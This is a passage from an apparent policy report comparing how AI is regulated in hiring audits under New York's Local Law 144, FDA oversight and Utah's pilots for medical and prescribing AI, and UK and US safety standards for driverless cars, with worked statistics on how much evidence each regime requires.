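A later search by Gerchick and colleagues lasted more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports. The audits covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. By one industry estimate, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to handle applications, though much of that software may fall outside the law. The law requires a new audit every year, but the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

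The two studies' results differ, probably mostly because the first counted individual ratios and the second counted whole audits. In the first, only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8, while in the second, 53% of audits had at least one ratio that low. An audit that covers two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and every combination contains 23 ratios, and one low ratio is enough to put it in the 53%. The second sample was also larger and more recent.

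### What the state's auditors found

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but state auditors who reviewed the same companies found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper.

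Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. (Their firm, DCI, sells such audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement.) The department declined to investigate all of them fully, so nobody has established how many were real.

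The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, which Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The comparison therefore shows how carefully the city checked employers that had at least tried to comply, but not how many others should have posted an audit and didn't.

### Why so few violations come to light

The employer decides whether the law covers its tool, and outsiders can't check that decision. A missing audit may mean that an employer uses no such software, gives its score too little weight for the law to apply, has never heard of the law, or has hidden a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and any of them may have been right.

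Employers also have a reason not to publish unfavorable audits. A published ratio below 0.8 could help someone suing for discrimination, and a lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fines, which are unlikely to deter an employer that doesn't expect to be caught. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. If employers are withholding bad results, that would also help explain why the ratios in the Cornell study looked so good.

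The city mostly waited for complaints. An applicant can complain about a missing audit only if she knows that a tool scored her, and an employer that ignores the law is unlikely to send her the required notice that it used one. Even people who knew had trouble complaining. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report that the hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. The very small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

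Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it could do so but rarely did. The department's reply supports the auditors' reading, since the department defended its reliance on complaints by citing limited resources. The department also said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

### What the city has done since

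The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more use of the city's technology office, and interviews and software demonstrations when it investigates. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them, which left the main weakness in place.

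WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, reports that the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. It lists algorithmic decisions among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that the administration's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

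It isn't yet clear whether any of this will lead to fines under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in June 2025.

### Can the law be repaired?

The law's defenders can reasonably call it a first step, because the public had almost no figures before 2023 on how commercial hiring tools treated different groups, and researchers now have a dataset. Wright and colleagues criticize the law but think it can make employers consider what their software does and whether they need it. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found others that had pulled back without any enforcement. It is unclear whether applicants gained, because human recruiters can be biased too and nobody has to publish impact ratios for their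 decisions.

The most useful fix would probably be to change which tools the law covers. Wright and colleagues propose including any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever weight the employer gives it. The shop chain could then no longer avoid the law by swapping two percentages. But employers would lose a reason to rely less on the software.

Both research teams also want a central public collection of audits. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit before using a tool and to keep old reports online, since some employers had replaced last year's audit at the same web address. With a wider definition and a compulsory register, a missing audit would be much stronger evidence of a violation, and the department could look for violators without waiting for a complaint.

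Better audits would need more than a register. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules leave auditors to decide how they get access to a tool, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend greater access, impact ratios calculated at the cut-offs employers actually use, error ranges for missing data, and checks for bias by age and disability. Drawing on an audit firm's experience, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also argue in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that future laws should address data reliability and the range of groups covered.

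A minimum impact ratio is a more doubtful idea. Wright and colleagues suggest setting one, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary, and note that employers who publish a poor result now have no protection from lawsuits. A minimum would at least give the ratio a legal consequence, but it would also tempt auditors to choose whichever data met it, and a tool that picked applicants at random would still pass. To find out whether the tools work, the city would also have to require evidence about job performance.

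Connecticut has drawn on New York's law but left out the compulsory audit. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that the state's new rules, which take effect in October 2027, require employers to tell applicants about the tool and the data it uses. Courts may also consider an employer's anti-bias testing when deciding a discrimination claim. That could give employers a reason to test their tools voluntarily, though applicants may never see the results.

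## Medical AI: approval before sale and checks afterwards

In the United States, the maker of a medical AI product usually has to satisfy a public agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), before selling it. Sellers of hiring software face no such check in New York or the EU. In Europe, private organizations called notified bodies review most medical software. The FDA treats software as a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. But many AI devices reach the market with little evidence from patients, and the FDA has chosen not to review some software.

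### How the FDA clears a device

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers simple devices such as tongue depressors, and most Class I devices need no review. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, including most AI devices. Class III covers devices that keep people alive or could kill them by failing, such as pacemakers. Their makers normally have to run clinical trials to get premarket approval.

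Most Class II devices are cleared through an easier route called 510(k). The maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not make the new device less safe or effective. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk has no predicate, so its maker files a De Novo request instead. If the FDA grants it, later products can use that device as their predicate.

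Some programs, for example, flag possible collapsed lungs on chest X-rays so that a radiologist reads those first. The maker of such a program might name a rival's program as the predicate and test its own on several hundred stored X-rays that specialists have labelled. It would report sensitivity, the share of X-rays with a collapsed lung that the program flags, and specificity, the share of X-rays without one that it leaves unflagged.

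The maker would not normally have to show that patients were treated sooner. As the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* points out, 510(k) clearance doesn't require prospective testing, in which researchers follow new patients instead of using old records. Testing on stored X-rays is cheap and measures the program's accuracy fairly directly, but it can't show whether radiologists start skimming the X-rays that the program didn't flag. Equivalence to a predicate also provides only as much assurance as the evidence behind that predicate, which may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device.

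### Changing a device without a new application

A maker normally needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining an AI model can easily have such an effect, so a firm might leave a mediocre model in hospitals to avoid the paperwork. The predetermined change control plan is meant to solve this problem. The maker describes future changes in its original application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry them out without applying again.

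The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a maker can include a plan in a 510(k), De Novo or premarket approval application. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists the plan's three parts: the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact.

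For the X-ray program, the plan might work like this:

1. The firm describes one change: retraining the model twice a year on images from additional makes of scanner. The program's purpose stays the same.
2. It specifies how it will collect and label the new images, and sets aside 1,400 X-rays for testing, 400 of which show a collapsed lung. Its engineers may not train the model on these.
3. It sets two floors. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be at least 90% for sensitivity and 85% for specificity. If a new version misses either floor, hospitals keep the old one.
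4. It assesses the risks of the change, such as extra false alarms that slow radiologists down, and explains how the tests control them.

In spring, the retrained model flags 376 of the 400 collapsed lungs (94%) and correctly leaves 880 of the other 1,000 X-rays unflagged (88%). The lower bounds of the confidence intervals are about 91% and 86%, high enough to pass, so the firm records the results, updates the labelling and releases the new version. If the test set had contained only 100 collapsed lungs, the lower bound for the same 94% would have been about 87%, and the model would have failed.

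In autumn, another version flags 388 collapsed lungs (97%) but leaves only 830 of the other X-rays unflagged (83%). The firm can't release this version under the plan, even though it found 12 more collapsed lungs than the spring version. The firm can retrain the model or file a new application arguing that finding more collapsed lungs justifies the extra false alarms. It would also need a new application to offer the program for children if the FDA had cleared it only for adults.

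The plan combines an outcome-based rule (the floors) with a prescriptive one (the test), and the FDA has to agree to both. That is stricter than the EU's approach to hiring software, where the provider alone will choose the threshold. But a fixed floor can let performance decline slowly. If the original program had a sensitivity of 97%, later versions could fall to 93% and still pass, missing 70 of every 1,000 collapsed lungs instead of 30. A plan can prevent this by also requiring each version to do at least as well as the original.

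Repeated testing is another weakness. A model whose true sensitivity is exactly 90% has up to a 2.5% chance of passing the sensitivity test by luck. A firm that tried 20 such models on fresh images could have up to a 40% chance of at least one passing. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or at least require the firm to report them all.

### What recalls reveal

Recalls give some idea of how often problems get past the FDA's review. A recall can mean fixing software or correcting a label as well as removing a product from use. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and linked 60 of them, about 6%, to 182 recall events. According to MedTech Dive, the most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed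 by delayed or lost functions.

About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that ordinary use quickly exposed faults that premarket testing had missed. But this figure probably overstates how early recalls tend to come, because a device authorised in 2024 had not had time for a late recall. The count of 60 devices is more reliable than the count of 182 events, because a single fault can generate several recall numbers.

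Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026) supports this finding. It examined 903 devices and found a higher chance of recall where information on supporting clinical studies was missing. It also estimated that reports of incorrect use were associated with a recall rate 3.3 times as high, but the 95% interval runs from 0.97 to 10.71, so the effect could be very large or nonexistent.

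These findings are correlations in largely overlapping sets of devices. Firms that skip clinical studies may also write worse software, in which case requiring a study wouldn't fix everything. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence* found that software changes contributed substantially to recalls, which is a reason to take the tests in change control plans seriously. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm Lee and colleagues' figures.

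A low recall rate doesn't prove reliability either, because someone has to notice a fault before a product is recalled. The hospital will know at once if the X-ray program crashes. But if the program fails to flag a collapsed lung and the radiologist reads that X-ray six hours late, the delay may look like an ordinary backlog.

Tinglong Dai, who co-wrote the 2025 study, proposed two remedies (Optometry Times, 2025). The FDA could require proper human studies before clearance, or it could grant approvals that expire unless the maker shows that the device works. Expiring approvals seem better suited to moderate-risk software, since hospitals could use the product while the maker gathered evidence. But the FDA would have to be willing to withdraw products that doctors had come to rely on.

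### Monitoring, and the software the FDA leaves alone

After sale, makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. These reports are a poor way to detect a gradual loss of accuracy, for instance after a hospital buys new scanners. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, but it had still not settled on an approach in January 2026. That month its commissioner, Martin Makary, announced that the agency was developing a "new regulatory framework for AI", according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026).

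The FDA also loosened its policy on software that advises doctors. Congress had exempted some of this software from device regulation in 2016. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exemption, so the X-ray program still needs clearance. To qualify, software must also support a health professional's decision and let the professional independently review the basis for its advice.

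The FDA used to hold that exempt software should offer a doctor several options, because a single answer is easier to accept without thinking. Under the January guidance, it generally won't enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is "clinically appropriate". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA didn't define that phrase. A program that recommends one antibiotic might therefore escape review because its maker believes there is only one sensible choice, even though a reviewer would want to check that judgement.

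The FDA will also pay less attention to some wellness products that take measurements such as blood pressure, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). It withdrew separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Akin's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026).

Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA's revised guidance on clinical decision support software changes. Akin calls the approach more deregulatory, while Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental shift because most of the earlier policy survives. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, thought it unusual that the FDA made such changes without seeking public comment. Covington is probably right about image-reading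 devices, which make up most of the AI devices the FDA has authorised. The change matters more for software that analyses a patient's notes and recommends what the doctor should do.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Brian Anderson, who runs an industry group, the Coalition for Health AI, said in an interview that a lack of proof that the tools work is a bigger obstacle than policy (Hughes 2026, *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*). In a sandbox, a regulator relaxes its rules for a limited trial. In Utah, the state's AI office and the agency that regulates the profession can jointly adjust how a rule applies to one product (Utah Office of AI Policy, *Frequently Asked Questions*).

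In October 2026, Utah let the company Nolla Health use AI to issue new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Adults pay $4.99 a month, fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the AI prescribes only treatments applied to the skin and that patients have weekly check-ins. Clinicians handle anything stronger.

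ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages of physician review for Nolla's AI prescriptions. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. For up to 500 more patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the final stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

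Under Nolla's agreement with Utah (Utah Department of Commerce, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026), the pilot runs for 12 months and is not a state endorsement. Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical or medical harm. It sends the state monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes, and state-vetted auditors may examine its data.

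The federal position is less clear. In July, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene in an earlier Utah pilot. But Nolla's software analyses images and prescribes without a doctor's decision, so on a plain reading it doesn't qualify for the 2016 exemption. Utah's agreement leaves federal law in force, and a state couldn't waive it anyway.

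### What a few hundred patients can prove

The rule of three gives the following 95% upper bounds. The first two rows match the sizes of Nolla's first and second stages.

| Cases reviewed, with no errors | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors in 10,000 prescriptions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Nolla's targets allow a worse record than this. At 95% agreement, physicians could disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions, which would put the upper bound on the disagreement rate at about 10%. Many disagreements would be harmless, since two dermatologists might reasonably choose different creams. But physicians who see the AI's choice before making their own may agree too readily.

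The target of no serious adverse events is stricter, but in the first stage it tests the AI and two physicians together. If the AI proposes a dangerous prescription and a physician stops it, no adverse event occurs. Evidence about the AI prescribing alone begins only in the second stage. That stage can include at most 500 patients, and if Nolla moved on after 200, the bound would be 1.5%.

Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had already tested more than 10,000 cases. If the cases were all independent and realistic, and the system made no errors on them, the upper bound on its error rate would be 0.03%. But KSL's article gives no error rate for these tests, and stored cases can't show new symptoms, such as a rash, that a patient might develop later.

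For mild acne, 500 error-free cases are probably enough to test for the most common errors. A poor choice usually leads to irritated skin or a cream that doesn't work, and the weekly check-ins should catch both. Besides the pilot, the safety argument rests on decades of experience with these drugs, which makes severe reactions unlikely.

The pilot provides much less evidence about patients who don't have acne. If one in 100 patients has a more serious condition that looks similar, 500 patients would include about five such cases. Even if the AI correctly referred all five to a doctor, its true miss rate for these conditions could be as high as 45%. Nolla could test this far more efficiently by collecting several hundred images of those conditions.

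The monthly sample is also weak at finding rare errors. If the AI issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five were wrong, a random 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time. A year of samples would do better, as long as the model didn't change.

### The same test for riskier drugs

Utah also lets a company called Legion Health use AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports that physicians check the first 250 renewals before they are issued, with a required agreement rate above 98%, and the next 1,000 after they are issued. Even if physicians found no errors in those 1,000, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be 0.3%, or 300 errors in 100,000 renewals. That is too many if an error means renewing a drug for someone who has become suicidal and needs urgent help.

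It would take about 30,000 renewals without such an error to show by counting alone that these errors happen less than once in 10,000 renewals. Legion reduces the risk mainly by restricting what the AI may do. The AI can't start a drug, change a dose or renew an antipsychotic, and patients must be stable and have had no psychiatric hospital stay in the past year. Patients who show any sign of suicidality go to a human clinician. These limits probably protect patients more than the review of 1,250 renewals does. But they work only if the AI recognises the warning signs, so Legion should test that separately.

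The state's first prescribing pilot, with the company Doctronic, began in January 2026 and covers renewals of many common drugs. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and about 10% after that, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting each class separately makes sense because a good record on one kind of drug is weak evidence of how the AI handles another. But 250 renewals without an error still leave an upper bound of 1.2% on the error rate, which is high for a drug whose dose needs frequent adjustment.

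In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day, in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that a physician still reviewed every renewal. That answered the concern about immediate danger, but not the question of what evidence should be required before the reviews end.

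In the first five months, the AI generally agreed with physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the state began an independent review. Officials involved members of the licensing board in planning the acne pilot.

Utah is drafting a permanent law for its 2027 legislative session. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider's evaluation of the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches that patient. Nolla's first stage would seem to meet that definition, but the weekly reviews in its second stage would not, because the patient may already be using the cream by then.

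## Driverless cars: proving safety by results

Driverless cars suit outcome-based rules better than most AI systems do, because crashes are easy to recognise and police and insurers already count them. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to such a rule. It aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and largely lets companies decide how to achieve that. The United States has detailed federal rules for brakes and lights, but no federal agency approves the driving software before a company puts it on the road. In both countries, serious crashes are so rare that cars must drive many millions of miles before regulators can reliably judge their safety from crash rates.

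### How safe is "careful and competent"?

The Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to the law firm CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Section 2, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to write principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer overall than they would be without those vehicles.

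A careful and competent driver is safer than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose such people drive 10% of all miles and have 40% of all crashes. Everyone else then has 60% of the crashes over 90% of the miles, so their crash rate is 0.60 ÷ 0.90, or about 67%, of the average. A self-driving car that crashed 20% less often than average would therefore be safer than today's average driver but less safe than a careful one.

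In June 2026 the UK government published its draft principles in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets a standard "equivalent to" that of careful and competent drivers, although the Act allows a higher one. Some respondents to an earlier consultation called that unambitious for machines that don't get tired. The government replies that nobody has defined a higher standard in a measurable way, that a draft United Nations regulation uses nearly the same phrase, and that extra requirements would delay cars it expects to save lives. The first reason is the most convincing, though "careful and competent" has no agreed definition either, and people in the government's public workshops found the phrase ambiguous.

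### From a phrase to a driving test

A self-driving vehicle will face three sets of checks in Britain. Type approval checks the vehicle against technical standards. To be authorised, it must then pass the "self-driving test" by showing that it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. Once it is in use, a regulator can demand data and impose sanctions, and a separate body can investigate incidents. The transport secretary must also publish a report each year on how well the whole fleet performs.

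The ten draft principles describe how a vehicle should behave. It should obey traffic law, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably, and operate only within its design limits. It should interact safely with emergency services and all road users, especially the most vulnerable. Under one principle, it should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group, so a car that protected its passengers at the expense of cyclists would fail. Under another, any comparison with human drivers should use sober, attentive, law-abiding drivers in places like those where the car will operate.

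A driverless car's behaviour is easier to test before launch than its crash rate. British driving-test and vehicle-approval officials have adapted the framework that examiners use for learner drivers, initially to assess commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to be admitted to driving-examiner training.

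The Act sets its goal as an outcome, but the decision to authorise a car will rest mostly on how the car behaves. The government reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. That is plausible but unproven. A human driving test can be short because examiners can assume a lot, for instance that anyone who stops for a cyclist can also tell a real cyclist from a picture of one on the back of a van. Software may pass the same test without being able to do this. A fixed set of test scenarios would also give companies a reason to tune their software to the test, as some carmakers did with emissions tests.

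### Why Britain has not set a number

Some respondents wanted a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government declined, mainly because it could not tell whether a car had met such a target when deciding whether to authorise it. Britain has no large driverless fleet. A pilot of 50 cars, each driving 40,000 miles a year, would cover two million miles a year, and a safe human driver could easily go that far without a serious crash. The government also pointed out that risk varies between types of road and that some police forces have had trouble recording collisions, which makes local comparisons unreliable.

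These are good reasons not to require a number before authorisation, but weaker reasons to do without one afterwards, when the annual report will have to show whether the fleet is as safe as it is meant to be under the Act. The government has not yet decided which measures the report will use.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The industry group ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supported the draft. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the final principles to go to Parliament in 2027. Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary papers, reports that the full framework should be ready by late 2027. Until then, companies can run trials and pilots. Wilson's *UK Automated Vehicles Bill and Autonomous Taxi* (2026) reports that Uber and the software firm Wayve have launched a taxi service in London in which humans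 still supervise the automated cars.

Driverless cars have effects that crash rates don't measure. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) also considers congestion, disabled passengers' access and taxi drivers' jobs.

### American rules for hardware, reports for software

US federal vehicle standards are largely prescriptive, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. The standards were written for cars with human drivers. For example, they require a brake pedal, which is useless in a car with no driver's seat. In June 2026 the Department of Transportation proposed dropping that requirement for vehicles built only for autonomous driving. Popa (2026), in *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*, expects this to help Tesla's Cybercab and Amazon's Zoox.

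The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, relies on crash reports and recalls to oversee the software that does the braking, because removing the pedal rule doesn't create a rule for that software. Since 2021 its Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes that happen while an automated system is driving or within 30 seconds after it stops. NHTSA uses the reports to look for defects, and a company that finds a safety defect must recall the affected vehicles. Early versions of the order covered even trivial contact, but a 2025 amendment raised the threshold closer to the one at which human drivers report crashes to the police.

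Federal policy may be moving towards rules on how driverless cars behave. *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, July 2026) reported that the administration was developing requirements for their conduct on the road. NHTSA plans to ask for comments on repeatable tests of driving ability and on ways to track safety results. The Department of Transportation has also urged companies to keep their cars out of the way of police, fire engines and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. None of these steps yet amounts to federal approval of driving software.

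California goes further and requires companies to get state permits before they test or deploy driverless cars. In 2024 the state also passed Assembly Bill 1777. From July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, since there is no driver to ticket. The notice gives the state a record of bad driving that didn't end in a crash, though it is not a fine. The law also lets emergency officials order a fleet out of an area.

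### Why deaths are the slowest measure

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. They used a US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If each mile without a death counts as one trial, the rule of three's upper bound of 3/n falls to that rate at

n = 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

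A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The required distance depends on the benchmark. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 for 2022, which would cut the distance to about 224 million miles.

A fleet whose true death rate was half the human rate would still have about a 78% chance of failing this test by having at least one death in 275 million miles. Once some deaths have occurred, showing that such a fleet is safer than human drivers takes far more driving.

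Safety can be tested sooner on less severe outcomes because they are more common. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, publishes estimates of how often human drivers crash in the cities where it operates. Applying the rule of three to those estimates gives these distances.

| Outcome | Human rate | Miles without one needed to match the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Death (US, as used in 2016) | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million |
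| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million |
| Crash in which any airbag deploys | 1.61 per million miles | 1.9 million |
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million |

No large fleet will keep driving 14 million miles at a stretch without a serious crash, because other drivers will sometimes hit its cars. Researchers therefore compare crash rates instead of waiting for a clean record. The table still shows roughly how much faster some measures give results than others.

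Insurance claims provide evidence even sooner. People often don't report crashes to the police, but they have a financial reason to report them to an insurer. Liability claims also give some indication of who was responsible. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. The national rate would predict only about 0.3 deaths over that distance. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with newer cars with modern driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

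All these measures are substitutes for the death rate. A system that prevented thousands of minor collisions but occasionally failed to detect a pedestrian while driving at high speed could have excellent injury and claims figures but a poor death rate.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

The latest peer-reviewed comparison of crash rates is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo's own researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. It covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody in the driver's seat, up to January 2025. According to the British government's paper, the study's main result was an 85% reduction in crashes with serious injuries, along with 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 82% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists.

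The serious-injury result rests on few crashes. At a human rate of 0.21 per million miles, average drivers would have had about 12 such crashes over that distance, so an 85% reduction means Waymo had about two. The improvement is clear, but with so few crashes the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 40% to 98%.

Waymo has since extended the comparison on its website, using the same methods. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles and had 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark, or about three crashes where average drivers would have had 58. The same calculation gives a narrower plausible range of about 85% to 99%. The distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but Waymo says it hasn't driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

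The human benchmark takes several steps to build:

1. The researchers take crashes from state police records and divide them by the miles that people drove in the same counties.
2. They keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo used, which excludes freeways.
3. They raise the figure for crashes with any injury, because an estimated 32% of these never reach police records.
4. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since busy districts have more crashes per mile.

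Without the third step, the human rate for crashes with any injury would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, but Waymo's reduction would still be about 74%, down from 82%.

### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, tried a different method. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study submitted to a journal in July, started with 1,692 federal crash records from 2021 to 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and removing those that weren't real crashes, weren't on public roads or didn't involve automated driving left 736. The researchers read the description of each one and judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported only 22% of them to the police.

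Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. There were no deaths in Waymo's crashes during the study period, but that is weak evidence of a lower fatal crash rate, because a fleet with the human rate in the same data would average only about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles and would have none about a third of the time.

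Judging crash descriptions is subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against the driverless cars. The results also varied by city and type of crash. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. For crashes involving cyclists, its rate was 19% higher, but this estimate was based on three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to 269% higher.

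The choice of human benchmark can greatly change how much safer Waymo's cars appear. In San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27. Waymo's figure includes unreported crashes and gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars work. Those adjustments are sensible, but with a fivefold gap between benchmarks, any exact percentage reduction in crashes is unreliable. Waymo's cars still appear safer, since their current rate of 0.67 would be about 47% below even the lower benchmark.

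### What the comparisons leave open

"Safer than the average driver" is a lower standard than the one in the British Act. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) objects in its headline that the standard is too low. Waymo compares its software with an attentive, unimpaired driver in simulations, but nobody can calculate such drivers' crash rate directly because nobody knows how many real miles they drive. In the earlier example, where careful drivers crash a third less often than average, a 68% reduction would meet the standard but a 20% reduction would not.

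Driverless cars also often travel empty. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. This probably explains some but not most of the fall in injuries, because Waymo reports a similar reduction in crashes that set off airbags, which deploy whether or not the car is occupied.

Cheap driverless taxis could also add traffic. If driverless cars crash at one fifth of the human rate per mile, five driverless miles produce as many crashes as one mile driven by a person. A taxi trip that replaces a car journey would therefore almost always reduce crashes, but one that replaces a train journey or a walk adds some driving risk.

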